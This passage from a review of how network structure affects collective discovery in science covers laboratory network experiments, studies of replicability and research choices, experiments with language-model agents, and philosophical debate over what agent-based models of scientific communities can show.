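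After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than the average model in the rings. By the fifteenth and final round, the rings were ahead in all eight trials, both on average and in their best model. Four of the rings found the best possible model, but none of the fully connected groups did. If the two networks were equally good, the chance of the same one winning all eight trials would be about 1 in 128. People in both networks explored equally often, but those in the rings started from more varied models and so discovered more.

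Brackbill and Centola built their task to match Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. Players could change only one variable at a time, and the program returned them to their previous model if the new one was worse. Copying was the only way to change several variables at once. The experiment shows that slow networks do better than fast ones when real people work under these rules. It doesn't test whether scientists work under them, although Brackbill and Centola argue that strict standards and pressure for constant improvement create similar conditions.

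The table compares the three later experiments.

| Task | Size of group | What differed between networks | Can a player jump to any solution? | Which did better in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a map | 16 | How far news travelled | Yes | Faster networks |
| Combining ingredients | 6 | Whether pairs worked apart before meeting | No, some need earlier discoveries | Pairs that worked apart |
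| Choosing variables | 10 or 20 | Whether players saw the best models in the group or only their neighbours' | Only by copying | Slower network |

The labels "fast" and "slow" are relative to each experiment. In Brackbill and Centola's rings of ten, two players were about 1.7 steps apart on average, closer than in any of Mason and Watts's networks. Mason and Watts compared sparse networks that spread news at different speeds and never tested a complete network, so their result does not contradict the finding that complete networks can converge too early.

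The timing of contact may matter as much as the amount. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and of AI agents, cites evidence that networks which become denser over time can beat any fixed network. In such networks, people first explore alone and then pool what they have found, as the pairs did in Derex and Boyd's game. In the simulation in *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents could work together on new solutions as well as copy existing ones. Groups that only copied often did worse than agents working alone, and the best network depended on how much agents copied and collaborated. Mason and Watts's players, by contrast, did better together than alone.

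Most of this evidence bears on the landscape models and not on Zollman's. Players in the three later experiments saw the true value of every solution they tried, so an unlucky result could not make them drop a good one, and they could not develop the illusion of understanding that Louis and Dubova describe. Experiments in which people estimate quantities come closer to that problem. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, people who could see one another's estimates became more alike in their opinions and more confident, while the group's error grew.

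There is also some evidence that exchanging information and exchanging theories have different effects. In an experiment with 16-person networks, people in tightly clustered networks gathered more varied information than people in looser ones but proposed less varied theories. Scientists in a field might therefore do better to work closely together when dividing up the search for data, but develop their explanations separately.

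### Which published claims hold up

Experiments with students and volunteers last about an hour, while a scientific field lasts for decades. Published papers cover those decades, but the scientists who wrote them weren't randomly assigned to networks.

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, examined published claims that a particular drug or chemical raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared 51,292 such claims from 3,363 papers with the results of a large programme of automated experiments. Claims that appeared in one paper agreed with these experiments 19% more often than expected by chance. For claims that appeared in several papers, the figure was 45.5%, with a wide uncertainty range of 22% to 74%.

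They then looked more closely at 2,493 claims with two or more published findings. Claims from centralised communities, in which the same authors contributed to many of the papers and used similar methods, held up less often than claims from independent teams with more varied methods.

A replication is weaker evidence when the second team shares the first team's mistakes. In the earlier example of a field that tests mostly false hypotheses, an independent replication raised the chance that a finding was true from 64% to about 97%. If the second paper came from the same people and repeated every flaw of the first, the chance would stay at 64%, even though there would still be two papers supporting the finding.

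The result fits the general claim that a community can be too closely connected, but it doesn't favour one model over the others. In Zollman's model, researchers go wrong by giving up a good treatment too soon, which would leave few papers to examine. The gene claims look more like the judges who copied a verdict, or the nine laboratories with the same faulty instrument. The study also can't separate the effect of shared authors from that of shared topics. Some interactions may be hard to measure, attract only a few specialist laboratories and produce unreliable claims however those laboratories are organised. Agreement with an automated experiment is evidence that a claim is correct, but not proof, because the automated method also makes errors.

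Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, studied what scientists choose to work on. They represented biomedical knowledge as a network in which a publication links two molecules by reporting a relationship between them. Their model predicts which link scientists will report next from how many links the molecules already have, a sign of their importance, and how far apart they are in the network, a sign of the problem's difficulty.

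Rzhetsky and colleagues fitted the model to millions of papers and patents from 30 years. They found that scientists mostly added knowledge around molecules that were already important, and did so more over time. If scientists chose molecules in proportion to their number of known relationships, they would study a molecule with 1,000 relationships 200 times as often as one with five, even though the second might have more left to discover.

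Rzhetsky and colleagues then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network. The strategy scientists actually used was efficient when little was known, but inefficient once a field had matured. Taking more risks and publishing failed experiments would have made discovery considerably faster. The cautious strategy suits a career that needs steady output, so scientists may have good personal reasons to follow it. Thoma's explorers faced the same trade-off, helping the community but discovering less themselves.

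This is a closer test than the laboratory experiments in one respect, since the model's settings come from what scientists did. But the publication record can't show why they made those choices. They may favour famous molecules because colleagues do, because funders do, or because those molecules cause common diseases. The estimate of how much faster science could go comes from a simulation on a network of published relationships, and nobody knows how a bolder strategy would fare with relationships that no scientist has looked for.

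AI tools may be narrowing the range of topics further. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists with one another's work. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws research towards areas with plenty of data.

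This narrowing of topics is in the same direction as the simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, in which uniform AI advice made research teams more alike, but the cause may be different. The simulated teams converge because they get the same advice, while scientists may converge because they all need large datasets. Productive scientists may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would account for some of AI users' advantage in papers and citations. A narrower range of topics also doesn't show that science has become less reliable. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, teams lost diversity and still did better when problems separated neatly into parts.

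### Communities of AI agents

Researchers can now run network experiments on language models, which are cheaper than people and available in any number. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, put 16 copies of an open-weight OpenAI model into Mason and Watts's game, using the same eight networks and 60 new maps. With ordinary instructions, the agents did about as well in slow networks as in fast ones. With one added sentence instructing them to make their first guess at random, they did better in the faster networks, as people had. Adding that sentence raised scores by more than three times the difference between the best and worst networks.

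The added sentence matters because copies of one model tend to start in the same place, here near the centre of the map. On the hardest maps, only about 5% of positions scored 80 or more out of 100. Sixteen random guesses have about a 56% chance of hitting at least one of them, but 16 agents that start at the same spot have in effect made a single guess. He and colleagues also found that the agents mostly copied their neighbours' positions with little regard for their scores. People copy more selectively, so the experiment measures how AI agents behave and is weak evidence about human scientists, even where the results agree.

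Groups of language models sometimes resemble human groups in other ways. Hemmatian and colleagues cite studies in which AI agents performed best in moderately sparse networks, and groups with more varied values did better until extreme differences made them unstable. Agents that preferred others with similar values gathered into closed clusters.

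## Why the models disagree and what they can show

Philosophers have used these simulations to argue both that scientists should share more and that they should share less. The table compares the main families of models, and its last column gives each family's usual result. Nearly all of these results have exceptions.

| Model family | The truth | What agents exchange | What adoption means | Signal of success | Outcome measured | Does social learning help? |
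|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two treatments (Zollman) | Which treatment cures more patients | Patient results | Using the treatment one's own credence favours | Noisy | Whether everyone settles on the better treatment | Yes on easy questions; on hard ones, sharing less can be safer |
| Two treatments with distrust, conformity or selective reporting (O'Connor and Weatherall, Weatherall and colleagues) | The same | Results that some agents discount or select | In some versions, matching the neighbours' choices | Noisy, sometimes filtered | True consensus, false consensus or a split | Usually less than with full trust and full reporting |
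| Landscapes (Weisberg and Muldoon, Thoma, Pöyhönen) | The worth of each approach | Where others have been and what they found | Moving to or near a colleague's approach | Exact | How much of the worth the community uncovers | Often, if some members go their own way |
| Interdependent choices (Lazer and Friedman, Fazelpour and colleagues) | The value of each combination | Solutions and their scores | Copying all or part of a solution | Exact | Final quality of solutions | Yes at first; fast copying does harm on complex problems |
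| Opinions (Hegselmann and Krause) | A number between 0 and 1 | Opinions | Averaging nearby opinions | None, but evidence pulls truth-seekers towards the truth | Distance from the truth | Yes, if people with evidence stay in contact with the rest |
| Observed choices (Martins) | Which of two theories is better | The theory each neighbour uses | Growing surer of the neighbours' theory | Experiments that never mislead | Support for the better theory | Only if experiments carry enough weight |
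| Arguments (Borg and colleagues) | Which theory can answer every attack | Arguments and attacks | Switching theory | Accurate but incomplete | Support for the best theory | Yes |
| Research methods (Smaldino and McElreath) | Which hypotheses are true | Published findings and methods | Inheriting a successful lab's methods | Number of publications | Share of false findings | No, unless careful work also pays |
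| Theory-building (Louis and Dubova) | Regular patterns in a noisy world | Data and parts of theories | Copying parts of a theory that fits better | Inflated by fitting | Average, best and worst theories | Copying apparent success improves the worst theories and harms the best |

The models disagree mostly because they differ in what the agents communicate, how accurately the agents can see which theories succeed, and whether the modeller scores the average theory, the best theory or the eventual consensus.

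### What counts as communication

Assaad argues that models of scientific communities give contradictory results because "communication" means something different in each. Zollman's results favour less exchange in some communities, while Hegselmann and Krause's favour more. Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson found that frequent communication in their simulation, Laputa, can produce false agreement and strong polarisation, and in 2017 they advised scientists to publish late and rarely.

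In Zollman's model, researchers share raw results. In Hegselmann and Krause's model, agents average their opinions, which resembles the Equal Weight View in philosophy, which says that people who disagree should split the difference. In Laputa, an agent who is sure enough testifies yes or no, and her listeners weigh the testimony by how much they trust her.

To compare these three channels with no communication, Assaad's program runs four versions of the same group in parallel on the same tests, so luck in the evidence can't explain a difference between them. Assaad varied the share of tests that favour the truth from 51% to 90% and gave each agent between two and eight neighbours. Each condition had 400 runs, 100 for each of four network densities. Another set of simulations used agents who misread the evidence.

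Among agents who read the evidence correctly, averaging was slower than sharing tests because the mean of several credences is lower than the highest of them, so a few doubters slow the group down. Testimony misled groups even when the tests were very informative, because each report counted as much as a test. If an agent's two neighbours both say "no" in a round, a single favourable test can't cancel their reports.

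Agents who misread the evidence multiply their odds by an extra factor of $e^{\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a fixed bias between −0.1 and 0.1. If this applies to every test, the logarithm of an agent's odds on the truth changes per test by an average of

$$(2f-1)\,\ln\frac{f}{1-f}+\delta,$$

where $f$ is the share of tests that favour the truth. At $f=0.55$, the average change is 0.02 plus the agent's bias. Every agent whose bias is below −0.02, about 40% of them, therefore grows surer of the falsehood as she sees more tests. For the most negatively biased agent, this remains true until $f$ reaches about 0.61.

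Sharing tests gives such agents more evidence to misread. With unlimited tests at $f=0.55$, 60% of the group would be certain of the truth and 40% certain of the falsehood. That group would score 0.6 on Assaad's scale, compared with 0.75 for a group that had seen no evidence. Averaging would move credences from 1 to 0.8 and from 0 to 0.3 in a large, well-mixed group, raising the score to about 0.78. No agent would change sides, so a modeller who counted only the agents leaning towards the truth would see no benefit.

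The comparison shows how much the channel matters, but it can't settle the disagreement with Zollman, because Assaad's agents, unlike Zollman's researchers, never stop receiving evidence. The published results also average over the four network densities, so they don't show whether sparse networks do better than dense ones. Comparing all three channels among researchers who test only the treatment they favour would test Zollman's worry more closely.

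Assaad concludes that modellers who want to advise scientists should show either that their version of communication fits the community in question or that the result holds for other versions too.

### What agents see and what modellers measure

Suppose theory A is worth 10, theory B is worth 8, and a scientist copies whichever scores higher. If the scores are exact, as in the landscape models, she always copies A. Copying can still harm the community by ending work on other approaches, but more data would not prevent this, because she already knows exactly what both theories are worth.

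If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4, she copies B 36% of the time. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 and she almost never copies B. This is the situation in Zollman's model.

Suppose that B's supporters have tested it only where it works well, which adds 3 to its score. The scientist copies B 57% of the time with the small amount of data and 96% with the large amount. More data of the same kind makes her mistake more likely, as it did for the researcher who mostly tested younger patients. However, if B looks good only because its supporters fitted it too closely to a small sample, more data helps.

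Even when two models produce the same community, the choice of measure can change whether it counts as a success. If six of ten researchers are certain of the better theory and four are certain of the worse one, Zollman would count this as a failure, because he requires everyone to agree on the better theory. O'Connor and Weatherall would call it a permanent split. By the measure that Borg and colleagues used in 2018, it is a success, because no theory has more supporters than the best one. Assaad's scale gives it 0.6. Its score would be close to the highest possible if judged by its best quarter of theories, as Louis and Dubova judge some of their results, and close to the lowest possible if judged by its worst quarter.

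Because of these differences, much of the conflict between the models is only apparent. Social learning could help on average and still harm the best theories, and it could have opposite effects when results are noisy and when they are exact. We can't tell from these findings which model resembles a particular science.

### Possible, but under what conditions?

Many philosophers say that these models provide how-possibly explanations, which show how something could happen without showing that it did. Rosenstock and colleagues suggested reading Zollman's model this way. Frey and Šešelja reply that a bare possibility may teach us nothing. They borrow a caricature from Paul Pfleiderer's work on the misuse of models in finance and economics. A model of drinking that left out liver disease, lost jobs, drink-driving and every other effect of alcohol except pleasure would imply that people should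 drink all day. The model describes a possibility of a kind, but it doesn't help anyone predict what would happen if real people drank more or less.

Frey and Šešelja argue that a model becomes useful as evidence when its result holds after modellers vary the parameter values, as Rosenstock and colleagues did, and replace idealised assumptions with realistic ones. If the result disappears when the assumptions become realistic, the idealisation produced it. Modellers also need to calibrate the model by setting its values from facts about the case they want to explain.

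Frey and Šešelja tried this on the ulcer research that Zollman had used as his example. In their version of his model, the two theories start with success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. The better theory's rate then climbs towards 1 and the other's falls towards 0, since antibiotics now cure about 90% of ulcers and antacids fewer than 30%. They took the history to be at least 90 years long, including 30 years in which nobody pursued the bacterial hypothesis, so they kept only the runs in which a false consensus occurred and lasted less than a third of the time. About 7% of the runs on a ring met this condition (21,705 of 309,932), compared with 0.6% on a complete network (1,802 of 310,010). They concluded that wide sharing of results was probably not the cause of that neglect, and that researchers had more likely given up a theory too quickly or not criticised one another's work enough.

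This is evidence against Zollman's explanation, but it isn't decisive. The ring reproduced the history about twelve times as often as the complete network. A historian who had thought a complete network was ten times as likely as a ring to describe the field would now think the two about equally likely.

Koskinen and colleagues cite historical work showing that researchers had virtually abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published his biopsies in 1954. If so, wide sharing of Palmer's paper can't explain why they abandoned it. The calibration would also need to change. If the consensus on acidity began in 1940, for example, it lasted about 40 of the 90 years, so the filter should have accepted runs with a longer false consensus, and more of the complete networks might have passed.

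Koskinen and colleagues draw a different lesson from the episode and propose combining models with case studies. A detailed history can suggest which mechanisms were at work, and a model can then show what those mechanisms would do in other conditions. The results may suggest further cases to examine. They think a model can be useful without accurately describing any episode, because models are mainly for developing theories about how social mechanisms work.

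They are equally cautious about relying on case studies alone. The philosopher Justin Biddle studied Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew after it caused heart problems. He traced the failure to the influence of the company's marketing staff on its research, and proposed that scientists without industry funding should argue the public's side before the American drug regulator. One case can reveal such a mechanism, but it can't show how common it is or whether the remedy would work.

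In *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, Šešelja (2022) places models on a scale according to the kind of explanation they provide. In a how-actually explanation, one thing happened because of another under conditions that researchers can specify and know were met. A causal how-possibly explanation also specifies the conditions, but they may not hold in any particular case. In an "epistemically opaque" explanation, the conditions are unknown. New models usually start out opaque, and tests like those that Frey and Šešelja recommend can move them along the scale. Modellers also have to check that their program follows the rules they set for it, because Weisberg and Muldoon's program did not follow theirs.

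Zollman's original result was opaque. It established that a community could abandon the better theory because its members shared too much, without establishing when. According to Šešelja, later work has supplied at least three conditions:

- The question is hard.
- Nothing else, such as stubbornness, keeps the rival theories alive.
- Work on one theory reveals nothing about its rival.

Šešelja also counts laboratory experiments, including Derex and Boyd's, as support for the result. That support is weaker than it looks, because bad luck could not mislead the players in those experiments.

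Making a model more complicated doesn't necessarily bring it closer to real science. In an earlier paper, Šešelja explains that a simple model has few parameters to vary, but testing its idealisations may require building new models. A complicated model makes it easy to remove one assumption at a time, but has too many parameters to vary thoroughly. Šešelja puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model represents real research. If a model needs no such proof because its result is obvious, it is unclear why anyone needed to simulate it.

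### Models as tests of intuition

Other philosophers, such as Conor Mayo-Wilson and Kevin Zollman, defend idealised models by comparing them with thought experiments, without claiming that the models describe real science. According to Daily Nous, in *Computer Simulation as "Core Philosophical Method"* (2020), they distinguish six purposes of thought experiments and argue that simulations sometimes serve five of them better. A philosopher who imagines a community sharing its results has to guess what would happen, while a program can compute it from stated assumptions. If the purpose is only to show that something is possible, they think a plausibility argument and a simplified historical case can be enough.

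Pesonen argues in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems* (2024) that models also change their users' intuitions. Modellers usually begin with a familiar formal template and then interpret it. Zollman took his from Bala and Goyal, who already knew that extra links can leave a society worse off. Pesonen thinks much of the discovery was seeing that scientists face the kind of choice the template describes. Zollman then used simulations to check which results still held for scientists. Others, including people who never ran a simulation, could then use the same picture to discuss theory choice.

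Pesonen thinks we should judge such models as we judge analogies, by whether they help people form hypotheses, draw correct inferences and understand one another. This is a fair standard for much of the work, but we still need evidence, because we can't tell whether an inference about real scientists is correct without studying them. Pesonen accepts that a bad analogy can produce a false sense of understanding, and that empirical claims need separate support.

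Transient diversity shows what this approach can achieve. Modellers have found many ways to keep scientists working on rival theories for a time, so Pesonen infers that the benefit of this diversity is a robust principle, whatever produces the diversity. However, most of the supporting results come from variations on Zollman's template, so they share its assumption that scientists stop learning about theories they don't use.

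Aydinonat, Reijula and Ylikoski (2020), in *Argumentative Landscapes*, recommend judging a model by the argument it supports and by comparing it with related models. On this view, Zollman's 2007 paper began an argument about communication, which the re-analyses and rival models continued. Weisberg and Muldoon's landscape model has gone through the same process. Comparing related models can reveal that a result is fragile when a single paper would not, but models that all share an idealisation may agree for that reason alone.

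### Should scientists communicate less?

The advice to communicate less spread well beyond simulations. Frey and Šešelja quote K. Brad Wray, who cited Zollman when arguing that full communication would harm science. They also quote Strevens, who suggested that scientists might do better not to give too much weight to their colleagues' beliefs.

The claim fails as general advice. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit disappears when one treatment is clearly better, and Frey and Šešelja found no advantage for sparse networks once scientists were reluctant to abandon their theories. Koskinen and colleagues add that it is hard to see how anyone would restrict information now that science favours open data and rapid publication, and that scientists without access to others' results might spend years on a project already shown to be a dead end.

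The claim is much weaker, and well supported, if it is read as a how-possibly explanation. Zollman's single counterexample is enough to refute the belief that more communication always helps a rational community, but it gives no reason to withhold results in any actual field.

A scientist could check the claim once Šešelja's conditions are added, but few fields are likely to meet all three. The third condition fails when a researcher compares her preferred drug with a rival in the same trial, because she learns about both. The second fails where two schools have defended their own theories for decades.

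Several models support the slogan for different reasons, and this is easy to mistake for robustness. Each has its own remedy:

| Why more communication does harm | Model | A remedy other than silence |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck persuades everyone to stop testing the better option | Zollman | Run larger studies or pay for exploration |
| Yes-or-no reports drown out the evidence | Assaad's version of testimony | Share the data behind the verdict |
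| People mostly pass on evidence that their own side already favours | Stein and colleagues | Meet people who disagree |
| Everyone copies the same solution too early | Lazer and Friedman | Copy less strictly, or compare results later |

A funder who knew only that less communication worked better in four models might cut conferences when the problem in her field was small trials. As an analogy in Pesonen's sense, though, the claim is useful even without precise conditions, because it prompts people to ask whether anyone will still work on a theory after a widely read negative result.

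### Is the answer built in?

In all these simulations, the programmer decides what is true. As Koskinen and colleagues point out, modellers take the goal of inquiry as given and study which social arrangements help to reach it. Two simulated communities can face the same hidden truth and differ only in their network, so the truth can't by itself explain why one did better. A critic may object that the models assume what they ought to explain, which is how a community without access to the answer could ever find it. That objection is strongest against anyone who uses a simulation to show that science discovers truth, which few modellers do.

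But even if a model's result doesn't depend on assuming that a truth exists, it can depend on what the modeller assumes about that truth. In Zollman's model the success rates never change, so a community that abandons the better treatment can stay wrong forever. In Frey and Šešelja's version the gap between the rates grows, which guarantees that everyone eventually returns to the better theory. They therefore had to measure how long a community takes instead of how often it succeeds.

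The argumentation model is similar. As Šešelja explains, Borg and colleagues define the best theory as the one that can answer every attack on it. A scientist who knew every argument would therefore recognize it, so mistakes come from not having heard enough arguments. That makes it much less surprising that communication helped. Complete information would not have the same effect in a field where all the available evidence points the wrong way, as biopsies with the wrong stain did.

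Whether the agents can state the truth also matters. Zollman's researchers choose between two treatments, one of which is better by definition. Louis and Dubova's agents build theories that may be too simple for their world, so they are closer to scientists who lack the right concept. But their scoring assumes that someone can measure how far each theory falls short, and it doesn't reward a theory that predicts poorly but leads to a better one.

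Another response is to leave the hidden truth out of the model. *Scientific Liquidity Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates researchers controlled by language models, who choose whether to do research, publish, replicate, collaborate or adopt a tool. The program counts papers, contacts and solved problems. A community of ten produced 68 papers in 100 steps, and a community of 18 produced 274 in 200 steps. Only six replication attempts, all in the larger community, had recorded outcomes, and all six failed.

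These counts can't show whether the communities were right. The program has a fixed list of 510 problems and marks one as solved when an agent's research action succeeds. Each community solved exactly the problems its disciplines could reach, given which problems the program required them to solve first. Replications succeed or fail by a random rule that depends on factors such as programming skill and the clarity of the paper, not on whether its finding is true. Smaldino and McElreath's careless labs would look excellent if judged by their number of papers, and their unreliability can be seen only by checking their findings against the hidden list of true hypotheses.

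Even without a hidden truth, the modeller's definitions shape the findings. In the smaller community, Wu and colleagues found three links between researchers when they counted similar topics, 26 when they counted contacts and two when they counted joint papers. Whether that community is densely or sparsely connected therefore depends on how a connection is defined.
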